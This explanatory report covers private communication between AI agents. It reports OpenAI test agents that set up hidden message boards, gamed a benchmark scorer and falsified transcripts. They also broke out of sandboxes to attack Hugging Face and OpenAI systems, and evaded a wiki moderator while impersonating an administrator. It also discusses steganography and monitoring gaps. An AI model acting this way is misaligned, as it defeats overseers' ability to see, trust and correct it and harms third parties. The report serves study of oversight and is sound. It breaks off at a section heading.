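# Private communication between AI agents: effects on oversight, accountability and competition

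## Private communication between agents: forms, uses and objections

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a code shell or a payment account. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop of planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and starting again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. Organisations increasingly run several agents together, and agents from different organisations have begun to interact, sometimes through common message formats such as Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol. People cannot always read the information these agents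 exchange.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term is older than AI, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies to AI agents the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency, which both deal with the difficulties of having someone else act for you. An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch and correct agents: a user, the company that deploys them, the developer of the software, an auditor or a regulator. A channel is any route by which agents pass information, such as a chat room, an e-mail account or a file that two agents can both edit. A channel can be open to one overseer and closed to another, so calling it "private" means little without saying whom it is closed to.

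### One bargain and five readers

Suppose a furniture maker needs 10,000 hinges. It tells its purchasing agent to pay at most $3.00 apiece and to keep that limit private. A supplier has told its agent to accept no less than $2.20. The buyer's agent first offers $2.40. Meanwhile, the supplier's agent writes to a rival supplier's agent, and the two agree that neither will quote below $2.80. Five parties might want to read some of these instructions and messages.

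| Reader | The buyer's ceiling, $3.00 | The offer, $2.40 | The suppliers' pact, $2.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Set it | Has every reason to read it | Pays for it without knowing |
| Supplier (the counterpart) | Would gain by it at the buyer's expense | Receives it | Takes part through its agent |
| Rival supplier | Could price its own bid by it | Could undercut it, or match it | Takes part through its agent |
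| Software developer | Can often read it, if it hosts the buyer's agent | Same | Can often read it, if it hosts a supplier's agent |
| Competition authority | Ordinarily has no need of it | Needs it only in an investigation | Needs it to prove the offence |

Hiding the buyer's $3.00 ceiling from the supplier is ordinary confidentiality. Any price between $2.20 and $3.00 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and a supplier that knew the ceiling could push for the full 80 cents a unit, or $8,000 on the order. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) argues similarly that a seller that can estimate one consumer's maximum can set a price for that consumer alone, while a seller without that information has to price for the whole population. Hiding the pact from the authority, by contrast, harms the buyer. If open bidding would have brought the price to $2.50, the pact costs the buyer at least $3,000,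 and it lasts only as long as the authority and the buyer don't know about it. The supplier's own managers may not know about it either. The same encryption software would protect the ceiling and the pact equally well.

Keeping the $2.40 from the rival supplier can help competition, because suppliers that see each other's bargains as they happen can match prices without agreeing to. More openness is therefore not always better, even for a buyer that only wants a low price.

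### Four ways to miss a message

An overseer may not know that the channel exists. The furniture maker can read every message on its purchasing platform and still miss a shared folder that both agents can write to. In July 2026, groups of OpenAI agents formed a secret message board and worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Agents can also hide a message inside a permitted one, a practice known as steganography. For example, the supplier's agent might quote delivery on the 28th to signal a price of $2.80, and an overseer who read the whole exchange would have no reason to suspect it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites research in which AI agents proved capable of communicating in this way.

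Alternatively, the overseer knows of the channel, and may even have copied all the traffic, but has no key to decrypt it. To read the messages, the overseer needs the key or a readable copy from either end of the channel.

Agents can also exchange messages that people can access but not understand. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, describes the best-known case. In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over how to divide up books, hats and balls. They used reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more frequent, and gave the bots no incentive to keep to English. The bots drifted into a shorthand in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else." The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain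 with people, but newspapers wrongly reported that they had shut the bots down in alarm. Kahn considers the same drift unlikely among agents whose models have finished training, but quite likely if developers come to train agents continuously with one another. Reid and colleagues also include communication that drifts until humans can't understand it among the system-level failures to prepare for.

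Finally, an overseer can have a complete, legible record and still not read it. If the furniture maker's agent conducts 400 bargains a day at 30 messages each, a person spending ten seconds on each message would need more than 33 hours to read one day's 12,000 messages. Reid and colleagues describe oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. Software can do some of the reading, but the overseer then depends on what it flags.

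Different forms of private communication need different remedies. Giving an authority the key to an encrypted exchange achieves little if the agents wrote in their own shorthand, and requiring agents to write in plain English will not reveal a folder that no one has found.

### Encryption, logs and chains of thought

Encryption in transit protects a message as it travels between one machine and the next. The buyer's agent encrypts its offer, and the marketplace's server decrypts it on arrival, then encrypts it again for the supplier's agent. An eavesdropper on the network cannot read the offer, but the marketplace operator can. With end-to-end encryption, only the two agents hold the keys, so the server passes on text it cannot read.

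Who can read an end-to-end encrypted message depends largely on where it is decrypted. If a developer runs the buyer's agent on its own servers, the message is decrypted there, and the developer can usually keep a copy. End-to-end encryption therefore stops those who carry a message from reading it, but does not by itself stop the principal or the developer. In its usual forms it also leaves visible who wrote to whom, when and how often, which may be enough to draw an investigator's attention to two rival suppliers.

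A log is a stored record of what agents sent, received and did. If either end keeps a readable log, the buyer, or an authority with a legal order, can use it to recover an exchange that no carrier could read. A log of encrypted text, without the key, reveals little beyond the fact and time of contact. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can later establish from records what happened and who was responsible. It therefore depends on who keeps the log, in what form, and whether anyone could have altered it since.

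Chain of thought is the text that a model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers. The report in The Indian Express compares it to notes to self. It can contain information that the messages leave out, such as why the supplier's agent chose the 28th in the hinge example. But developers do not always show it to the companies that use their models, and it may not accurately describe how the model arrived at its action. Overseers who have access to it can use it as evidence of why the model acted, but not as proof.

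Talk of secret channels is much weaker evidence than any of these records. In January 2026, posts on Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that people were only supposed to watch, called for encrypted channels hidden from humans. Kahn reports that a researcher linked two of the three most viral screenshots to human accounts marketing messaging apps and found that the third post did not exist. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts, an indirect measure, to estimate that people influenced 54.8% of the accounts active enough to classify and that 15.3% ran on their own. It could not determine where the claims about secret languages came from. Calls for a private channel also do not show that a working one exists. *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by the security firm Wiz of a flaw in the site, describes 4,060 "private" conversations between agents that were stored unencrypted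 in a database anyone could access.

### The case for privacy

Trade secrets come first, since an agent that cannot keep one is of little use in a negotiation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of whether agents stay loyal to their principals, treats leaking one as a failure. In one item the agent sells a used car with an asking price of $15,000 and a floor of $12,000 that it must not reveal, and the other side opens by asking for the lowest price it would take. (The same briefing tells the agent not to mention that it is an AI, a secret that is harder to defend.)

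Encryption offers no protection here, because the counterpart is the intended reader. *When Agents Shop for You* sets out an experiment on the problem, in which a buyer's agent shops for headphones over as many as four rounds of conversation with a seller's agent. In one version the agent has a description of the consumer and no budget figure, in the other a strictly confidential maximum of $200. The question is how much of the consumer's valuation reaches the seller when nobody deliberately discloses it. Words are not the only way for it to leak. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) identifies four signals in the conduct of a bargain:

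- the speed of replies, which gives away urgency
- the shape of the path by which an agent gives ground
- the size and rate of its concessions
- the number of rounds before its offers settle

If the buyer's agent raises its offer from $2.40 to $2.70 in large steps and then by only a cent at a time, the supplier can guess that the offer is near the buyer's ceiling. An agent's ability to keep a secret from a counterpart therefore depends partly on how it bargains.

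When agents exchange personal data, the worry is usually that intermediaries will see it. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a proposed privacy framework, gives the example of a loan application in which one agent requests a credit score from another and the reply passes through three more agents. Those three don't need the score, but they could all read it unless it was encrypted so that only the requesting agent could.

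Agents need to protect their messages from attackers even when they have nothing to hide from each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes agents as vulnerable extensions of their principals, through whom an attacker can extract private information or cause actions the principal would not want. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists among the threats that attackers may intercept messages, impersonate agents and plant malicious instructions. Its proposed architecture has agents sign their messages so that recipients can check who sent them and that nobody altered them on the way. It also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement true without revealing the facts behind it. In principle, the furniture maker's agent could prove that an offer is within its spending limit without revealing the limit. The same architecture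 monitors the messages between agents and the tools they use, so it is evidently meant to provide security without preventing oversight.

The remaining argument for private communication is speed. Facebook's bots developed their shorthand because it was efficient, and agents that don't have to write for a human reader can save time and computing costs. The loss of legibility is a by-product, and whether it is acceptable depends on how much the agents save and what they are doing.

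Most of these reasons justify keeping messages secret from outsiders, carriers and counterparts, but they give little reason to stop the furniture maker from reading its own agent's messages. The exception is information that the other side will disclose only to the agent. For example, a supplier might let the buyer's agent check its costs as long as the buyer never sees them.

### The case against

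The first loss when agents communicate privately is supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Reid and colleagues, finds that agents' failures are distinctively risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. Reading agents' messages is one such opportunity, since messages often precede the action. An overseer who can't read them can still watch payments, orders and file changes, which may be enough for many tasks. But this evidence comes late and sometimes shows too little. The hinge pact, for example, leaves no trace in the buyer's accounts except a price of $2.80, which might equally reflect the cost of steel.

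Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. When a purchase goes wrong, the buyer will want to know whether its agent misread an instruction, the counterpart deceived it, or an intruder posed as the counterpart. Readable messages do not always settle this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone holding an agent's exposed access token could act as that agent on Moltbook, so a post under its name did not establish who was behind it. Private channels make this harder because the people who might notice an impostor cannot see the exchange. *Governing AI Agents* includes a warning that agents may end up like satellites "lobbed into orbit and then forgotten" if there is no way to identify them, their makers and those with authority to turn them off. If both sides keep signed messages and logs, these records answer part of this objection without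 opening the channel to everyone.

The third objection is that private communication may hide collusion, which *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. In explicit collusion, rivals communicate and agree to keep prices up. In tacit collusion, they make no agreement, but each keeps its prices up because it has learned from watching the others that a cut will provoke cuts in return. Buyers may pay the same price either way, but competition law generally forbids the agreement and is much harder to apply to parallel conduct without one. The paper warns that when agents communicate in non-human channels, it may be difficult to identify collusion at all, let alone tell which form it takes.

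This objection has limits. Suppliers' agents that collude tacitly need no private channel, and an authority that could read every message would find no agreement in them. Managers also formed cartels in hotel rooms and by telephone long before AI agents existed. Agents make collusion easier, since two programs can reach and revise an understanding many times a day without any manager having to know. A readable message between the two suppliers' agents could prove that a suspicious pattern of prices came from an agreement, so the colluding parties have more to gain from hiding it than an honest bargainer has from hiding a ceiling of $3.00.

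## The unsanctioned message board behind the Hugging Face attack

About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They organised it on a message board on a server that OpenAI ran. Most of the messages were in abbreviated English, and OpenAI staff had come across an earlier version of the board in May. The channel was therefore private only because people did not know it existed or did not recognise its purpose.

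Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first notes between agents to the clean-up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's report gives more detail on what the agents did with the board. OpenAI's own account is almost the only evidence of what its staff knew and when.

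### From the first note to the shutdown of 5 July

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, computing environments isolated from the internet and from each other. Many agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared login to an internal store of software packages, run on a program called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for an upload. The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. The shared login already let them write to the store, so they could do this without hacking it.

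By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet through a flaw in the store. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The company does not identify the team or say what the team did with this information.

A month later, security staff also learned of the message board. On 26 June, agents took administrator rights over the store while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can break into software. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the store both as an improvised message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

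The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity brought the store down late on 4 July. Staff investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt store running without the shared login, and they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The rebuild erased the agents' messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

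At that point, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The company does not fully explain why, but its report contains some likely reasons. The agents' conduct did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it could take specialists from several teams. OpenAI's incident plan had no procedure for escalating misbehaviour by models. The company had also monitored chains of thought mainly in agents that write code for it, and much less in research runs.

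The response of 5 July fits this explanation. Security staff treated the problem as a compromised server and closed the route to administrator rights, but nobody seems to have asked why separate agents were working together or whether they would do it again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the sighting in May and the alert of 27 June among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

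### The new board and the intrusion

By 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages again, this time in folder names in the rebuilt store. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale. OpenAI notes that the research model's training had overlapped with the weeks the first board was in use. Wiping the store would not have removed anything the model had learned from the old notes.

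METR traces the main board to a single agent, which took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and noticed other agents using the same store. Its first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for ideas about a software bug that seemed to lead nowhere. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours the agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and by METR's account they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts (the records of what each agent wrote, ran and received) and reject any flag obtained in the wrong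 way. Although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, the agents spent most of the following days trying to fool the scorer they expected. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent read files on a Hugging Face server that should have been inaccessible. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents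 stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI knew nothing of this while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the software store. By then, agents had got into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs but did not yet suspect a link to Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July, when Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

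### The figures and their basis

The numbers that news reports quote for this incident rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents | Agents that took part on the main board up to 13 July | METR; close to the 1,196 transcripts that a text search for the board turned up |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | About 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some thousands of entries that are harder to classify | METR; sorting 1.2 million entries copied from the store, most of them fragments of files |
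| About 700 agents in the attack | Agents that attacked Hugging Face or did work that clearly served the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials | METR; an AI model's classification of about 1,300 transcripts |
| 198 of 898 tasks | ExploitGym tasks for which no model has ever produced a correct answer | OpenAI; many attempts in its own tests |
| 93% | Share of the tasks discussed on the board that belong to those 198 | OpenAI; method not published |

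The last two rows are the best evidence for why agents sought each other out. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, only about 15 of the 700 solvable tasks can have appeared there. Agents that could solve their tasks evidently had little use for the board. OpenAI also found that agents that could spend longer reasoning were more likely to join it.

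ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness, yet only 22% have never been solved by any model. The gap may exist because a model can sometimes reach a flag by another route, which OpenAI's scoring would have accepted.

### What the agents gained by communicating

The most obvious gain was division of labour. Ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], started giving out work. Some agents tried to swap in easier programs for the ones they had to attack. Others studied the scorer or looked for ways to falsify transcripts. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random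 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could post HOLD to keep others from changing something, or VETO to stop a plan. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

Sharing findings saved the agents from repeating each other's work, and it drew more of them into the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that Hugging Face's server would disclose files. Within hours, the share was above 90%. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few wrote that it was unethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Far more often, the agents carried on anyway, and one said it did so because its task was impossible and its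 peers were already doing it.

The board also let agents help each other in a less familiar way, by putting their own tasks at risk. An agent's run normally ends when it submits an answer, so it can't learn on its own what the scorer does next. An agent that was about to finish could leave behind a script to report on the scorer, and other agents could use the result. The script might spoil the agent's own score and could not improve it. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly agents that had little budget left or thought they had already ruined their chances.

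The recruiters could be insistent. Agent KAM1196A had promised to take down its own target program as an experiment, then tried to put this off for two hours. Taking the program down would almost certainly have made the agent fail. Another agent told it to honour the commitment because the result would save hundreds. In its reasoning, KAM1196A weighed its remaining budget against the value to the others and favoured going ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did so. A different agent, 53927, agreed to a test that might crash its environment. It never posted again, and the others warned each other not to repeat the test.

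METR believes that the agents together reached results that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. This is clearest in the experiments where one agent's run ended and another received the result, since a lone agent cannot do that. However, nobody ran the same tasks without a board for comparison, and METR finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined.

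Communication also spread errors. PHASEONE10841 told its successor as a fact that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag, and the successor planned its work around that claim. The board also began to take the place of human supervisors. One agent considered e-mailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped it. The veto prevented one kind of harm, but both agents were looking to other agents for permission during an operation that no person had authorised. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

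### Reconstructing events from the messages

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It worked from a copy of the board that OpenAI had taken on 20 July and from the agents' transcripts, which included their unedited chains of thought. The team traced messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them, and so worked out which agents had led each project and how ideas had spread.

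OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators tried to trace messages about the attack from the board to their authors, most of the authors were not in the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a plain text search for the board. In a new test on 100 random messages, the investigators found the exact action that had sent the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. They could measure what the transcripts missed only because the store had kept the messages separately.

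The investigators could not read all the material themselves. A team could have managed the 63,000 messages, which would take one person 175 hours at ten seconds each. But many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even if each held only one million, reading 1,300 of them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

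METR says these analysis agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check. There was also a new kind of conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one incident, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but is not confident that it would have caught them.

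The messages were also hard for people to understand because they left out nearly all the context, although they used English words and computing terms rather than an invented language. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, but it was the name of the agent organising much of the work. A monitor that checked messages one at a time for suspicious content could easily have made the same sort of mistake.

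### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain one or more false entries, though the share of all entries that are false is far smaller. The agents had found ways to make the record show one command while a different one ran, or to show output they had chosen. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials. METR thinks its search missed some, and it cannot rule out subtler falsification.

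The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. But an entry written to fool a scorer will also mislead an investigator who relies on the records.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the monitors work from a separate record, or if OpenAI meant only the deletion of past entries, which METR did not see succeed either. Neither report settles the point, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

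The transcripts still have value despite the falsified entries. The steps an agent took to prepare a false entry appeared in the transcript, and the agents wrote openly about the plan in their chains of thought. METR found no sign that they disguised this reasoning. An agent that falsified its actions without mentioning it in its reasoning would be much harder to catch. Investigators can reduce that risk by comparing records kept by different systems, such as the store's copy of the messages and Hugging Face's own evidence of the intrusion. Any rule requiring logs must therefore specify who writes them, because an agent that controls part of the logging system can change what the record shows.

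The agents had a similar problem with one another, since anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures and sent 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed instruction, apparently without checking the signature.

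### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI holds that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". It trains its models to delegate parts of a task to other agents and exchange information with them through a dedicated tool, because this makes the work faster. In its view, the problem arose when agents on unrelated tasks extended this habit to channels that nobody had provided. When the company reviewed chains of thought from training, it found that agents had occasionally done this before. Some had left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or a test, others had inferred from the notes that other agents were present, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

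In one of the training runs behind the research model, the frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more significant cases, such as an agent passing on data it was not supposed to share, rose sharply. Counting unauthorised messages alone would not have revealed this increase. The evidence was in the chains of thought all along, and OpenAI looked for it after the attack.

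OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Its own findings about training cast doubt on that description, because the models were already inclined to set up improvised channels, even if the impossible tasks were unusual. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written for Planned Obsolescence by one of METR's investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

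The company also argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the conduct. It had switched some of them off for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the standard instructions and software of its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested.

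These results make a repeat among ordinary customers less likely, but they come from OpenAI's own tests. The safeguards were outside METR's remit, although METR thought that one of them, the cyberattack filters, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The experiments OpenAI describes measured attacks on infrastructure, so they do not show whether the safeguards would have stopped agents from setting up a message board.

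By 26 August, OpenAI had announced measures to strengthen both isolation and supervision. It is restricting the research systems' outside connections, running high-risk code on more strongly isolated machines and building tools to halt whole groups of tests at once. It is also extending its monitoring of chains of thought and aims to cover every model with access to tools. A monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of the triggers in a new scheme for escalating incidents.

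OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and changed nothing. The rule that staff should pause when in doubt is therefore the more important remedy, because the failure was in deciding how to respond to the alert. Its success will depend on whether staff feel free to stop expensive research over an alert that may turn out to be harmless.

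### The limits on METR's investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover the earlier episodes in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the company's response or its planned remedies. They also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen, or whether it was part of a wider pattern that might include the posts OpenAI agents made on public wikis. METR could not run the research model, which had powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

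OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited verbatim extracts from chains of thought to 30, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits. It acknowledges that it wanted companies to stay willing to invite investigators, and that this affected some of its judgements in drafting, but it stands by its findings.

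METR's requirements for an independent inquiry include running all the models involved, having access to complete transcripts or environments, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case, METR got most of the transcripts and spoke at some length with nine researchers, but it could run only the less important of the two models and did not search the training data.

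Online critics were blunter. Some objected to the report's narrow scope and to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which that model had taken part. Others argued that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation can edit the text and decide whether the investigators may return. In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited the team back and gave it more data after METR pointed out gaps, and the published findings are unflattering to the company.

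The restrictions most limit what outsiders can establish about the people involved. METR could test its account of the agents against thousands of messages, but no outsider has published a comparable check on who saw the board in May, what the on-call staff considered on 27 June or what they told their superiors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the instructions the agents received and the sample messages that the company's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. State authorities may be able to obtain more. In the week the reports came out, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and Axios reports that attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

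## OpenAI agents posting on public wikis

While some OpenAI agents were using a hidden message board inside the company's network, others were exchanging messages on public websites. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found these messages in late August 2026 with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. On 4 September, the four published their data and a report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the group found around 18,000 messages under more than 3,700 names, written between 11 May and 22 June.

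Most of the messages were on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for software developers. Its operator, Helmut Leitner, runs it from Graz in Austria, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, although news reports called it a German website. The total of 18,000 messages covers several wikis, though many reports placed them all on DseWiki. The researchers told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, while Cornelißen gives 13,400 posts. The agents chose their own names and one agent could use several, so the 3,700 names are not a count of agents.

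### A timed research test

The agents had to look up information on the web over several rounds. From the second round on, they had far less time to answer, and some received questions that other agents had already answered, according to the dpa-AFX report *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. For example, an agent that had found a wage figure in the first round could post it for another agent that would have little time to find it. The agents also told each other which questions were likely to come next.

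The OpenAI agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it, according to researchers quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). The agents found a way to use their reading access to write on some old wikis.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives a timeline drawn from the report. The first test posts appeared on another wiki on 11 May, and agents began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Traffic rose sharply on 16 June, and over the next week agents made about 13,000 edits, more than one a minute around the clock. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July. The activity on DseWiki therefore lasted less than six weeks, although some coverage said "roughly two months".

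The agents also reacted to the moderator. On 19 June one of them warned that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. According to the dpa-AFX report, the agents wrote new posts faster than the administrator could delete them, and agents posed as an administrator from an account with an almost identical name. They also looked for weaknesses in the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputes.

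The researchers published their findings on a site called collusion.wiki. The collusion consisted of pooling answers during a test and did not involve prices. It still harmed Leitner, whose site filled up with junk, and OpenAI, which could no longer tell from a correct answer whether an agent had found it or copied it.

Nobody appears to have told the agents to cooperate, but it is less clear whether anybody told them to work alone, because the researchers saw only the agents' posts, not their instructions. Von Arx told Reuters "I doubt they're supposed to be coordinating with each other", a reasonable inference from the design of the test. There is stronger evidence that the agents were not meant to write on the web, since OpenAI later described agents "using the internet in unintended ways".

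It is also unclear how thousands of posts ended up on the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents that used the wiki, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. noze describes the wiki as a focal point, which usually means a place that people choose independently because they expect others to choose it too. The agents' chains of thought might show how this happened, but only OpenAI has them.

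### Tying the posts to OpenAI

The speed of the edits and their narrow focus on technical questions convinced the researchers that AI agents had written them. The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was weaker. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", but anyone can pick such a name, and people had posed as agents on Moltbook a few months earlier. Public server logs led to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies.

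Visits to the site were better evidence of OpenAI's involvement. The German technology site ifun reports in *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* that the researchers recorded visits linked to OpenAI on 21 June, and that the agents' activity fell sharply the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had probably found the posts and stopped the agents. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article that broke the story, Seetharaman and Satter also mention repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. An unrelated company would have had little reason to keep returning to a dormant German-language wiki.

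This evidence made OpenAI the likely source but did not prove it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers admitted the attribution was one of their educated guesses. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed in a statement on X that its agents were responsible, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports. The summary in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* predates that statement. The statement's full text, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, refers to an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites", but does not name the sites or the model, or give the number of posts. The account of what the agents were doing therefore still rests on the researchers' reading of the posts.

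### Who saw the posts

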